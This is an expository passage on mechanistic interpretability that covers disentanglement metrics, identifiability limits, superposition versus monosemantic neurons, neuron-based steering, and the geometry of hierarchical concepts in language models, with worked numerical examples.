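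Whether a representation counts as disentangled also depends on how its factors are divided. A subspace that stores position along two diagonal axes is disentangled if position counts as one factor, but not if horizontal and vertical movement count as separate factors and each diagonal coordinate has to be its own subspace. Higgins and colleagues assume that a useful division is already available, which is a strong assumption for language. Changing a sentence's tense is easy to undo, so it fits their definition well, but there is no obvious reversible transformation that turns dogs into things that are not dogs.

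### Why data alone cannot pick out the factors

Suppose a program draws shapes whose size $z_1$ and brightness $z_2$ are independent and follow the same bell curve (a standard Gaussian). Now define two new quantities:

$$u_1 = \frac{z_1 + z_2}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad u_2 = \frac{z_1 - z_2}{\sqrt{2}}$$

The variables $u_1$ and $u_2$ are also independent standard Gaussians, because the pairs $(z_1, z_2)$ form a round cloud, and rotating it leaves its distribution unchanged. A second program could therefore pick $u_1$ and $u_2$ at random, convert them back into a size and a brightness, and draw the same images with the same frequencies.

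A learning method that uses only the images cannot determine which program produced them. A representation that separates size from brightness mixes $u_1$ with $u_2$, and vice versa. People find size and brightness more natural, but nothing in the images favors them.

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that the same problem arises for any two or more independent factors with a probability density, Gaussian or not. Their construction turns each factor into its percentile, converts the percentiles into Gaussian values, rotates those, and reverses the first two steps. If both factors are uniform between 0 and 1, the point (0.9, 0.5) becomes (1.28, 0), then (0.91, 0.91) after the rotation above, and finally (0.82, 0.82). The point (0.5, 0.5) stays the same. So lowering only the first factor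 from 0.9 to 0.5 changes both new factors, although the new pair has the same distribution as the old.

The theorem allows the factors to combine in any way, including highly nonlinear ones. Linear mixing is easier to undo. Independent component analysis, an older statistical method, can do so when the factors are independent and not Gaussian. For example, two independent uniform factors fill a square, and the corners of a rotated square reveal the rotation. This is encouraging if networks store concepts linearly, but concepts in ordinary text are rarely independent. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) also notes that the theorem leaves out any structure real data may have, and that some methods may naturally favour the true factors.

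To find out whether existing methods did so, Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models on seven image datasets. The six methods they tested were all variants of the variational autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a few numbers (ten in this study) and reconstructs the image from them. On average, the choice of method explained only 37% of the variation in disentanglement scores. Method and settings together explained 59%, and the random seed accounted for the rest. Computing the scores required labels, and nothing the researchers could measure without them reliably identified the high-scoring runs.

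### What makes recovery possible

The most direct way to tell the two descriptions apart is to use labels, as linear probes do. Interventions also work, and they don't require naming the factors. If someone holds size fixed while brightness varies, $z_1$ stays constant but $u_1$ and $u_2$ both vary, so the two descriptions no longer fit equally well. Higgins and colleagues suggest that an agent could discover natural factors by acting on the world and noticing what stays the same. *Symmetry-Based Disentangled Representation Learning requires Interaction with Environments* (2019), a follow-up paper, goes further and treats interaction as a requirement.

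Pairs of inputs that differ in few concepts can also be enough to identify the concepts' directions. Suppose the network stores tense and sentiment linearly, as $h = a\,m_1 + b\,m_2$, with unknown directions $m_1$ and $m_2$. The difference between two sentences' activation vectors is a multiple of $m_1$ if the sentences differ only in tense, and a multiple of $m_2$ if they differ only in sentiment. Across many such pairs, the differences fall along two lines, which give the two directions even if a researcher doesn't know which concept changed in which pair. If the axes were rotated away from these lines, both coordinates would change in every pair.

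This argument assumes linear storage, sparse changes, and variation in which concepts change together. If tense and sentiment always change together, every difference lies along $m_1 + m_2$ or $m_1 - m_2$, and we can't determine the separate directions from the pairs. Atomic concepts that always occur together pose the same problem for the signature theory.

In 2025, Joshi and others used this idea to build a sparse autoencoder for language models that learns from the differences between paired activation vectors instead of the vectors themselves. According to Mueller and colleagues, sparse representations of these differences provably recover the concepts, whereas ordinary sparse autoencoders have no such guarantee. When Mueller and colleagues increased the correlation between two concepts in the training data, this autoencoder's recovery score stayed level. The score for linear probes started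 higher but began to fall once the correlation passed 0.5. Mueller and colleagues also list data from several environments and time-series data as sources of the missing information.

### Scoring a representation

When a researcher knows the true factors, the simplest score is the mean correlation coefficient (MCC). *CausalVerse* (2025), a benchmark for methods that try to recover causal factors, defines it by pairing each factor $z_i$ with a different learned number $\hat{z}_{\pi(i)}$ so that the total correlation is as high as possible:

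$$\text{MCC} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} \left|\text{corr}(z_i, \hat{z}_{\pi(i)})\right|$$

A perfect coordinate-wise representation scores 1. The sum-and-difference representation scores 0.71 when tense and sentiment are uncorrelated, even though a linear probe can recover both without error. For separate subspaces, *CausalVerse* uses $R^2$, the share of a factor's variance that the learned numbers explain.

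Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and colleagues (2022), in *DCI-ES*, split the question into several scores. They train a probe to predict every concept from the features and record how important feature $i$ is for predicting concept $j$. If $P_{ij}$ is the share of feature $i$'s total importance that goes to concept $j$, and there are $K$ concepts, the feature's disentanglement is

$$D_i = 1 + \sum_{j=1}^{K} P_{ij}\log_K P_{ij}$$

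A feature that matters for one concept scores 1, and a feature that matters equally for all of them scores 0. If there are two concepts and a feature's importance is split 0.9 to 0.1 between them,

$$D_i = 1 + 0.9\log_2 0.9 + 0.1\log_2 0.1 \approx 1 - 0.137 - 0.332 = 0.53$$

The score seems low for a feature that is 90% about one concept, and it depends on how many concepts the researcher measures. The same feature would score 0.77 with four concepts and 0.86 with ten, because the logarithm's base changes. The overall score $D$ is an average of the feature scores, weighted by each feature's importance.

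The other scores are:

- Completeness ($C$) applies the same formula to each concept, and is 1 if a single feature does all the work of predicting it. A concept spread evenly over 10 features scores 0 in a dictionary of 10 and 0.67 in a dictionary of 1,000.
- Informativeness ($I$) is 1 minus the prediction error of a probe powerful enough to extract everything the features contain about the concept.
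- Explicitness ($E$) measures how simple a probe can be and still do well. It is 1 if the simplest probe already reaches the lowest error, and 0 if the error falls in a straight line to the best possible value as the probe grows more powerful.

The sum-and-difference representation has $I = E = 1$ and $D = C = 0$, so a simple probe can recover both concepts but no single feature isolates either. Eastwood and colleagues prove that $D = C = I = 1$ guarantees recovery of the true factors up to reordering and a possibly nonlinear rescaling of each. The guarantee requires as many features as factors and a suitable measure of importance.

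These scores also depend on the size of the representation. On images with seven known factors, an autoencoder that represented each image with 5 numbers had an informativeness of 0.75 and an explicitness of 0.74. With 500 numbers, the scores were 1.00 and 0.93. High values of $I$ and $E$ for a very large SAE dictionary may therefore be partly due to its size.

### How the scores mislead

Suppose a network stores $2a + b$ and $a + 2b$, where $a$ is tense and $b$ is sentiment. If tense and sentiment are uncorrelated, the mean correlation coefficient (MCC) is 0.89. If their correlation is 0.9, the MCC rises to 0.99, although the network mixes them in the same way. *Who Guards the Guardians?* (Joshi, Saulus and colleagues, 2026) tested the common scores on artificial representations with known structure. When the factors were correlated, entangled representations had MCCs of up to 0.97. The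 disentanglement score $D$, by contrast, was too low for good representations.

$D$ can also be perfect when a representation lacks most of the information, since it only measures whether each feature serves more than one concept. In one test it stayed at 1 after the representation lost nine of its ten factors. With enough features, some will match a concept by chance. The MCC of random features grows roughly as $\sqrt{2\ln m / n}$ for $m$ features and $n$ examples, or about 0.44 for 16,000 features and 100 sentences, and 0.14 for the same number of features and 1,000 sentences. $R^2$ was more robust in most of the tests, but it cannot distinguish a coordinate-wise representation from a linear mixture.

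Joshi and colleagues also describe a case in which the list of factors is the problem. In an electrical circuit, temperature determines resistance, and resistance and current together determine voltage. A network that stores only temperature and current has therefore lost no information, but someone who lists all four quantities as factors would conclude that it has lost half of them. None of the scores distinguishes this case from a real loss of information.

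### Retention, leakage, purity and interference

Naowarat and colleagues use measures that do not require a complete list of factors or one number per concept. They find a subspace for one concept, then train linear probes inside it and on what remains of the activation vector after removing it:

- Retention is the accuracy for the concept inside the subspace.
- Leakage is the accuracy for the concept outside it.
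- Purity is the error rate for a second concept inside the subspace.
- Interference is the error rate for the second concept outside it, and so measures the damage from erasing the subspace.

They applied these to gender and profession in BERT, an early language model, using short biographies of people in 28 professions. They found subspaces in several ways, including ordinary logistic regression and LEACE, a method designed to erase concepts. All the numbers are percentages:

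| Subspace (method) | Retention | Leakage | Purity | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender (logistic regression) | 99.3 | 98.7 | 70.0 | 25.5 |
| Gender (LEACE) | 99.3 | 58.6 | 70.0 | 26.5 |
| Gender (ideal) | 99.1 | 53.5 | 70.0 | 25.3 |
| Profession (logistic regression) | 77.7 | 63.8 | 13.5 | 0.8 |
| Profession (LEACE) | 76.0 | 30.0 | 26.6 | 15.1 |
| Profession (ideal) | 74.7 | 30.0 | 46.5 | 0.9 |

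Both methods found a subspace from which a probe could predict gender almost perfectly, but removing the subspace found by logistic regression left gender almost as easy to predict as before. BERT evidently stores gender redundantly, so conclusions about a concept's geometry may describe only one copy of the concept.

Disentanglement was also asymmetric. Erasing LEACE's gender subspace barely affected profession, but erasing its profession subspace raised the error rate for gender from 0.9% to 15.1%. The gender subspace has only one dimension, so it can overlap less with other subspaces.

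A concept with an open-ended set of values can be hard to contain in a subspace, as results from the speech model HuBERT show. Speech sounds fitted well into a small subspace, but speaker identity did not. A 40-dimensional subspace computed from 1,172 speakers gave 60.9% retention and 39.7% leakage on new speakers. Enlarging it to 500 dimensions raised retention to 77.4% and cut leakage to 6.9%, but purity fell from 89.0% to 30.2%, which means that the speaker subspace now also contained most of the information about speech sounds. Erasing the larger subspace still raised the error rate for speech sounds only from 12.4% to 17.1%, presumably because HuBERT stores those redundantly too.

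### Capsules and depth

Tang, Saini and colleagues (2026), in *Capsule Lens*, measure overlap between regions. They take the activation vectors for 50 examples of a concept and compute their average direction. The concept's "capsule" is the narrowest cone around that direction that contains all 50, cut off at the lengths of the shortest and longest vectors. The disentanglement score is

$$\text{Dis} = \frac{\rho^+}{\rho^+ + \rho^-}$$

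where $\rho^+$ is the share of new examples of the concept that fall inside the capsule and $\rho^-$ is the share of other inputs that do. A capsule that admits both equally often scores 0.5, and a capsule that admits only the concept scores 1.

For 1,000 visual concepts, the averages over all layers were close to 0.5 in every vision encoder (the part of a model that processes images). They ranged from 0.504 in Qwen2-VL to 0.551 in the smaller of two versions of CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. In the language model Qwen2.5-1.5B, the average was 0.786 for concepts defined by particular words and 0.566 for broader categories labelled by people.

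The scores rose towards the final layers in several vision encoders but generally fell in the language model, especially for concepts defined by words. They may fall because early layers represent word identity more explicitly than later layers do. When Tang and colleagues trained a CLIP model from scratch, the cones in its last block narrowed from an average width of about 0.60 to 0.28, on a scale from 0 to 2, while those in earlier blocks widened.

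A network can get a low score even when it represents its concepts separately. Suppose every activation vector has three numbers: tense (1 or −1), topic (anywhere from −3 to 3) and a constant 10. To include every topic, the capsule for past tense has to be so wide that it also includes all present-tense sentences with a topic between about −2.2 and 2.2. If topics are spread evenly, that is 72% of present-tense sentences, and the score is 0.58. Yet tense has its own coordinate, and a linear probe would classify it without error.

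## Whether networks mix unrelated concepts in the same neurons

A layer contains infinitely many directions, and nothing identifies which one represents past tense. Neurons are easier to search because a network has a fixed number of them. A researcher can collect the inputs that activate a neuron and try to describe what those inputs share. If every neuron represented one concept, finding a concept would only require finding its neuron.

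Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several seemingly unrelated kinds of input. In a well-known example, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues reported in *Zoom In* (2020) that one neuron in InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014, responded both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. They also described a circuit, or group of connected neurons, in which the signal from a car detector seemed to spread into several neurons that mainly detected dogs. They concluded that the network was storing the car as a combination of dog neurons, from which later neurons could recover it, and called this superposition.

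*Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reports that, in AlexNet, another image classifier, explanations based on neurons are less complete and less interpretable than those based on principal components, the directions along which activation vectors vary most. For language models, Anthropic (2023) concluded in *Towards Monosemanticity* that the neuron "turns out not to be a natural unit for human understanding". Sparse autoencoders became the usual way to look for better units.

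### Storing more features than there are dimensions

Elhage and colleagues gave superposition a mathematical form in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). They trained tiny networks to squeeze a list of features $x$ into fewer numbers and then reconstruct it:

$$\hat{x} = \text{ReLU}(W^\top W x + b)$$

Each column of $W$ is the direction that stores one feature, and ReLU turns negative values into zero. With five features and two dimensions, the network stored only the two most important features, at right angles, when all five were active on every input. When each feature was zero 90% of the time, the network stored all five, with directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

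Two features in a single dimension are enough to show why. Let the first have direction 1 and the second −1, with $b = 0$, so that the network stores only the difference $x_1 - x_2$:

| Features | Stored number | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | (1, 0) |
| (0, 1) | −1 | (0, 1) |
| (1, 1) | 0 | (0, 0) |

The scheme fails only when both features are active. If each is independently active half the time, it fails on a third of the inputs where at least one is active. When that rate drops to 1%, it fails on about one in 200 of them.

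The features that can share space with the least interference are therefore those that rarely occur together, whether or not they are otherwise related. If trained networks use their neurons this way, the mixtures are arbitrary, and knowing that a neuron responds to cats doesn't help predict that it also responds to cars. But polysemantic neurons can also arise when a network has enough dimensions for every concept. For example, if one neuron stores the sum of tense and sentiment and another stores their difference, both neurons respond to both concepts, even though two neurons are enough to store each concept separately.

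### The least possible overlap

Suppose $m$ features have directions $f_1, \dots, f_m$ of length 1 in a space of $d$ dimensions, with $m$ larger than $d$. The overlap of two features is $f_i^\top f_j$, the cosine of the angle between them. The Welch bound, a result from signal theory, sets a minimum for the squared overlaps:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} (f_i^\top f_j)^2 \ge \frac{m^2}{d}$$

In the proof, all the overlaps form an $m \times m$ matrix. Its diagonal entries are all 1, so its eigenvalues add up to $m$, and at most $d$ of them are nonzero because the directions lie in a $d$-dimensional space. The sum of the squared entries equals the sum of the squared eigenvalues. This sum is smallest when those $d$ eigenvalues all equal $m/d$, so it is at least $d \times (m/d)^2 = m^2/d$.

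Each feature's overlap with itself contributes 1. Leaving these out, the squared overlaps of a feature with all the others add up, on average, to at least

$$\frac{m}{d} - 1$$

The pentagon meets this bound exactly. Each direction has two neighbours at 72 degrees and two at 144 degrees, and the squared cosines of these angles add up to 1.5, which is $5/2 - 1$.

A dictionary for a small language model might have 65,536 features in 2,304 dimensions. The squared cosines between a feature and all the others then add up to at least 27.4 on average, or about 0.0004 for each pair. The square root of 0.0004 is 0.02, so a typical pair is about 88.8 degrees apart, which is almost a right angle.

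Whether 27 is a lot depends on how many features are active. If the activation vector is $h = \sum_j a_j f_j$, reading feature $i$ from it gives

$$f_i^\top h = a_i + \sum_{j \neq i} a_j\, f_i^\top f_j$$

where the last term is interference. Suppose that active features have strength 1, and that the overlaps have random signs, follow a bell curve and are as small as the bound allows. If all the features were active, the interference would typically be about 5, which would drown a signal of 1. With few active, it is much smaller:

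| Other features active | Typical interference | Inactive features that read above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.09 | almost none |
| 50 | 0.14 | about 18 |
| 100 | 0.20 | about 480 |

A later neuron with a threshold of 0.5 would filter out nearly all the interference in the first row, so sparse activity can make superposition tolerable. The threshold does not protect against strong steering, because interference depends on the sum of the squared feature strengths. Steering a single feature to a strength of 10 disturbs the others about as much as 100 features at a strength of 1, and pushes hundreds of inactive features over the threshold.

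These figures are the best case for average overlap. Some pairs overlap far more, because related features often have similar directions. But the large overlaps can fall between features that never occur together, where they do little harm in ordinary use. The calculation also assumes that the 65,536 dictionary entries are things the network really represents, which researchers dispute.

### Crowding in the stream and crowding in the neurons

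The bound applies to any space with more features than dimensions, but the residual stream is more crowded than the feed-forward layers. Feed-forward layers usually have four neurons per dimension of the stream, so a layer in the example above would have 9,216 neurons, and the minimum total for the same features would fall from 27 to 6.

In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects something like superposition in the residual stream but not in the neurons. One reason is that the stream has a greater need for compression. Another is that superposition everywhere would produce too much interference, and correcting the errors would probably use more resources than superposition saved. A third is that when a model's weights were broken into separate components, the feed-forward layers had fewer active components than neurons.

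In August 2026, by contrast, Anthropic researchers Turner, Wu and Batson treated neurons as polysemantic in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, with each neuron contributing to several features depending on context. The paper also describes a problem that would remain even if each unit represented a single feature. Every unit writes to the residual stream along one direction, and every later unit reads from it along another. When the stream carries many features, many of these directions overlap by accident, creating apparent connections in the weights that serve no purpose in the model. Anthropic's team had earlier found many such connections in Claude 3.5 Haiku between features that were never active together across millions of tokens. Someone who read only the weights could mistake these connections for part of how the model works.

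### Cammarata's case for clean neurons

In October 2026 Cammarata, who co-wrote *Zoom In*, withdrew its best-known evidence in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an informal essay from the interpretability company Goodfire. Cammarata wrote that the leading examples of superposition were misreadings.

Cammarata now thinks that the cat-and-car neuron detects V shapes. *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, an article on the Chinese technology site 雷峰网, reports new evidence that pointed fox faces, flames and jets of water from a fireboat also activate the neuron, while round objects have the opposite effect. The older method used an optimiser to create an image that activated the neuron as strongly as possible. Because the training photographs contained so many cats and dogs, whiskers and fur appeared in these images and misled the people looking at them.

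The "dog" neurons in the other example turned out to respond to symmetrical objects that face the camera. The car signal passes through them to circuits for both cars and dogs. The superposition account requires a later part of the network to recover the car signal from the combination, but none does, and Cammarata knows of no other published circuit with the structure this account requires.

Cammarata proposes an alternative called "recursive generalization", in which a neuron extends during training from what it already detects to related things, then from those to others. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last stages would think the mixture was arbitrary.

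To test what happens when a network runs short of neurons, Cammarata cut one layer of InceptionV1 from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network from scratch, 雷峰网 reports. All ten neurons were interpretable, but each responded to a wider range of features. For example, one neuron for curves and rings replaced ten detectors for curves at particular angles. This result counts against the idea that a network short of neurons always mixes unrelated concepts. The 2022 theory predicts mixing only when features are rarely active, and curves and circles occur in nearly every photograph, so the experiment is a weaker test of that theory.

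For language models, the essay offers an estimate. The neurons in most recent models multiply two weighted sums of the activation vector $h$:

$$a = \text{SiLU}(g^\top h)\,(u^\top h)$$

SiLU is a smooth version of ReLU, so the first factor acts as a gate that is nearly closed when $g^\top h$ is well below zero. The neuron adds $a\,w$ to the stream, where $w$ is a fixed vector. When the gate is open, the sign of $u^\top h$ determines whether the neuron adds a positive or negative multiple of $w$, and Cammarata counts these two "poles" separately. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, about 90% of poles had one main function, often with minor related ones. Another 7% had two related functions, and 2–4% were not yet understood.

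These figures are far higher than those from 2023. In the small model Anthropic studied, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, and an automated project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its loosest measure. Both the models and the tools have changed since then, so the comparison doesn't measure how much neurons themselves have changed.

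### What counts as one job

The 90% figure depends on where one concept ends and another begins, as Cammarata acknowledges. A neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, so whether it represents one concept or several depends on whether those weak responses count. Similar idioms in two languages could also count as one concept or two. Cammarata considers the exact percentage unimportant and cares more about why things share a neuron.

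That answer is reasonable if the aim is to understand the network, but sharing a neuron matters more for editing. Suppose that a neuron's responses spread from yellow flowers to round yellow objects and eventually to broccoli. Recursive generalization explains how they came to share a neuron, but it does not let anyone switch off the response to flowers and keep the one to broccoli. Similarly, a V-shape detector is a coherent unit, but turning it down would affect the recognition of both cats and cars, to the extent that each depends on it.

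*Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) summarises a report in MIT Technology Review on broader doubts from critics outside Goodfire. Chris Potts of Stanford University thought the essay was little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how a top model works, and objected that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind called the work interesting but not a significant update. Cammarata replied that some readers had taken the claims too far and that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

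### Testing the claim on one model and then on 23

In November, Goodfire followed the essay with *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), which reports measurements on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each feed-forward layer in such a model consists of many small blocks called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. For every token, Tigges and colleagues kept the 320 strongest of the chosen experts' 4,096 activations in each layer and set the other 92.2% to zero. The model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token, rose by 2.9%.

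If the original loss was 2 on the usual logarithmic scale, a rise of 2.9% lowers the probability of the correct token by about 6% on average. That is a small drop given how much was removed, although an average can hide larger damage on rare kinds of text. An earlier paper, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026), also found feed-forward neurons to be as sparse a set of units as SAE features.

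A later study applied Goodfire's test to 23 open models, of which 17 were dense, meaning that they have no separate experts. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, fixed the rise in loss at 2.9% and measured how many neurons each model needed per token. The share fell with size in all four dense families, for example from 37.9% to 21.5% in Gemma 3. But the larger models have so many more neurons that the number needed still rose:

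| Family | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

A complete explanation of a single word predicted by the largest Gemma 3 model would have to account for about 4,600 neurons in each of 62 layers, even if each neuron had exactly one function. The result provides little evidence about how many functions a neuron has, and inneratom-ai has not yet run the labelling study that would test the 90% estimate.

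Two other findings qualify the original figure. Goodfire's test did not cover a shared expert that processes every token. With it included, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under the same rule, or needs 12% if all of them are ranked together. The router may also account for part of the result. In two other mixture-of-experts models, neurons looked unusually selective only on the tokens that the router sent them. When inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens with a standard clustering method instead, the neurons looked almost as selective, so much of the apparent selectivity came from sorting the tokens first. inneratom-ai has not run this check on Goodfire's model, where a token's identity has much less influence on which expert receives it.

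Tigges and colleagues also asked whether a neuron's strong activations have a short explanation. They traced which earlier neurons drove each activation and which later neurons it affected, then grouped similar cases into "modes". Most neurons had a single mode, or one with a much larger causal effect than the others. One neuron for Colorado had a rare second mode for tornadoes. They accept that some neurons are polysemantic.

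AI agents then wrote descriptions of the neurons, which other models used to make predictions:

- A judge model could tell passages that activate a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy.
- Activations simulated from the description, token by token, undid 73% of the damage from switching the neuron off, relative to the most that any simulation could have undone. This test covered only strong activations.
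- The descriptions were also good enough to write new text that activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

Together these results are good evidence against arbitrary mixtures, since no short description would predict an arbitrary one. But 95% accuracy against random text is less impressive when a neuron rarely fires strongly. Suppose a neuron fires strongly on one passage in a thousand, and the judge is right 95% of the time whether or not it fires. Out of 100,000 passages, the judge would correctly pick out 95 and wrongly pick out 4,995.

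The choice of text could also affect the results, because a neuron with one function on ordinary web pages might have another on a jailbreak. Bolukbasi and colleagues found in 2021 that explanations of neurons change with the dataset. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, makes a related objection to Goodfire's work. We can trust a description if it predicts what happens in new situations, and ordinary text may contain few of the situations that safety researchers worry about. The post suggests testing on jailbreaks, system prompts, gibberish, tokens known to cause strange behaviour, and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt.

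### What a neuron adds

Most of this evidence is based on what activates a neuron. Examining what the neuron then adds to the residual stream can give a different picture. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), written as part of Anthropic's fellowship programme, examines neurons in this way.

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, is a technique from Anthropic for reading out the concepts a model represents at its intermediate layers. It averages, over many tokens, how small changes at a layer affect what comes later, and it can be used to translate a neuron's fixed vector into words. Read this way, one neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds "John" both when the model recalls the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and when it recalls the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron responds to two unrelated topics, hacking and the Bible, but its output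 does the same thing in both cases. An automated description of what activates the neuron did not mention "John".

Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or less of the cases they sampled. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning in most of them. The conclusion depends partly on the lens, which can only show concepts it translates into words. In *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) report that noise from some tokens corrupts the J-lens average, and they have built a version that corrects for this.

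The 1% figure measures what a neuron adds on a single occasion, so it does not conflict with the older observation that the same neuron can be active in very different contexts. The John neuron is consistent with both findings.

### Neurons as handles for editing

Even an interpretable neuron may be a poor way to isolate or edit a concept, because it may represent only part of that concept and may also help represent others.

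Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, chose neurons by what activates them and what they add to the residual stream, without any further training. Adding these neurons' output vectors to the stream steered models about as well as trained methods did. As detectors of harmful text, the neurons generally beat keyword search but usually did less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, as one would expect if a single neuron covers only part of a broad concept such as harm.

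Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron as a "context-gated steering vector". The gate normally controls when the neuron adds its vector. A researcher who adds the same vector at every token bypasses the gate, so even a good description of when the neuron normally fires may not predict the effect. The effect also depends on the vector's strength. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single steering vector that produced four different behaviours at four different strengths.

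The *Neuron Persona Library*, an anonymous project, tested each of the 442,368 neurons in Qwen3-8B by adding the neuron's output vector to the residual stream, once in each direction, and asking the model "Who are you?". In 34,220 of 884,736 replies, or 3.9%, the model claimed to be someone or something other than an AI. For example, it said it was a smallpox virus when one neuron was pushed up. Another 4.0% of the replies were off topic. These results do not show that thousands of neurons store identities, because the pushes were up to 1.25 times as long as a typical activation vector, the test used only one question, and about a third of replies to strong pushes changed when the same prompts ran in different batches.

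The output vectors of Qwen3-8B's neurons would have to overlap even if each neuron represented only one concept. The model's residual stream has 4,096 dimensions, so by the Welch bound, the squared overlaps between one neuron's output vector and all the others must add up to at least 107 on average. Some of this overlap is presumably harmless repetition, with many neurons adding the same concept, but then no single neuron controls that concept.

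Suppose ten neurons each respond to past tense, and each adds 0.4 to the score of "did" relative to "do" as the next word after "The critics loved the film, and so". Together they add 4, which gives "did" a probability of 98% if these are the only two options. Switching off one neuron lowers this to 97%, and switching off five lowers it to 88%. Removing any one neuron therefore hardly changes the predicted tense, even though each neuron can be described accurately in one line.

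Switching off the John neuron could fail to remove one answer without affecting the other. It would weaken the answers about both the fourth Gospel and the password cracker, and the model might still get both right if other neurons also supply the name.

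## Concepts that contain other concepts

"Dog" and "animal" can't vary independently the way tense and sentiment can, because every dog is an animal. In this hierarchy, "animal" is the parent, and its children, "dog" and "cat", are siblings.

Suppose a network stores "animal" as (1, 0, 0), "dog" as (1, 1, 0) and "cat" as (1, 0, 1). Erasing "animal" by setting the first number to zero changes "dog" to (0, 1, 0), which still marks a dog but no longer marks an animal. A later layer that reads only the second number would still predict barking. To remove "animal" wherever the network uses it, an edit has to set all three numbers to zero. This also erases "dog" and "cat", but that loss is required to remove "animal" and so does not count against the edit's selectivity.

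Erasing a child concept carelessly does the opposite kind of damage, by removing part of the parent from the child's siblings. Removing the part of "cat" that lies along the "dog" vector (1, 1, 0) gives (0.5, −0.5, 1), so "cat" loses half of its animal component. Removing only the step from "animal" to "dog", which is (0, 1, 0), leaves "cat" unchanged and turns "dog" into an unspecified animal. If networks store hierarchies this way, the unit to edit for a child is the step from its parent, and the unit for a parent is its own vector plus every step below it.

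### Steps at right angles

Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, build this kind of selectivity into their definition of a concept's direction. They work at the very end of the model, where it compares the final activation vector with one stored vector $g(y)$ for each token $y$. The dot product of the two determines the token's probability. Adding $\alpha \bar\ell_w$ to the activation vector, where $\bar\ell_w$ is the direction for "animal", therefore changes the log-odds of "dog" against "cat" by

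$$\alpha\, \bar\ell_w^\top \left(g(\text{dog}) - g(\text{cat})\right)$$

Park and colleagues require that a push towards "animal" leave the relative probabilities of any two animals unchanged. If "dog" has a probability of 2%, "cat" 1% and "chair" 4%, the push may make "dog" and "cat" ten times more likely relative to "chair", but "dog" must stay twice as likely as "cat".

Every animal word must then have the same dot product with the "animal" direction. Park and colleagues use that number as the length of the concept's vector, so that they can add and subtract concepts. They prove that if such vectors exist for a parent $w$ and a child $z$, then

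$$\bar\ell_w^\top(\bar\ell_z - \bar\ell_w) = 0$$

so the step from parent to child is at right angles to the parent. The difference between two siblings is also at right angles to the parent. The siblings themselves form the corners of a simplex, which is a triangle for three siblings and a tetrahedron for four.

The theorem does not establish whether such vectors exist. Park and colleagues tested this by estimating a vector in the language model Gemma-2B for each of 593 noun concepts and 364 verb concepts from WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a hierarchy. Members of a concept should score 1 on its vector and other words should score 0. Members left out of the estimation scored close to 1, and random words scored close to 0. The difference between a child concept's vector and its parent's vector was nearly at right angles to the parent's vector.

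An edit from "plant" to "animal" raised the log-odds of animal words against plant words by 5.1 on average, and changed the log-odds of reptiles against mammals by an average of only −0.06. But the reptile–mammal changes had a standard deviation of 1.2, so the odds between a particular reptile and a particular mammal typically shifted by a factor of about three, up or down. The edit is selective for the categories but much less so for individual words. It is applied after the last layer, so its effect follows directly from the stored token vectors. Of the three premises, the result is therefore evidence about the one on storage, and it doesn't show what the intermediate layers do with a parent concept.

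### How much of the geometry comes for free

*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a critical blog post, reports that the same patterns appear for joy and sadness, for nonsense categories such as "toaster, penguin, jelly", and for random token vectors from an untrained model, none of which should show them. It attributes the patterns to the high dimension of the space and to whitening, a preliminary step that rescales the token vectors so that they vary equally in all directions and pushes them towards right angles to one another.

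If the vectors for the nonsense category's three words are exactly at right angles, as (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), the category's vector is (⅓, ⅓, ⅓). The step from there to "penguin" is (−⅓, ⅔, −⅓), and its dot product with the category's vector is zero. The test succeeds only because the category's word list includes "penguin". Gemma-2B has about 256,000 tokens in 2,048 dimensions, so its token vectors can't all be at right angles, but random vectors in a space that large are nearly at right angles.

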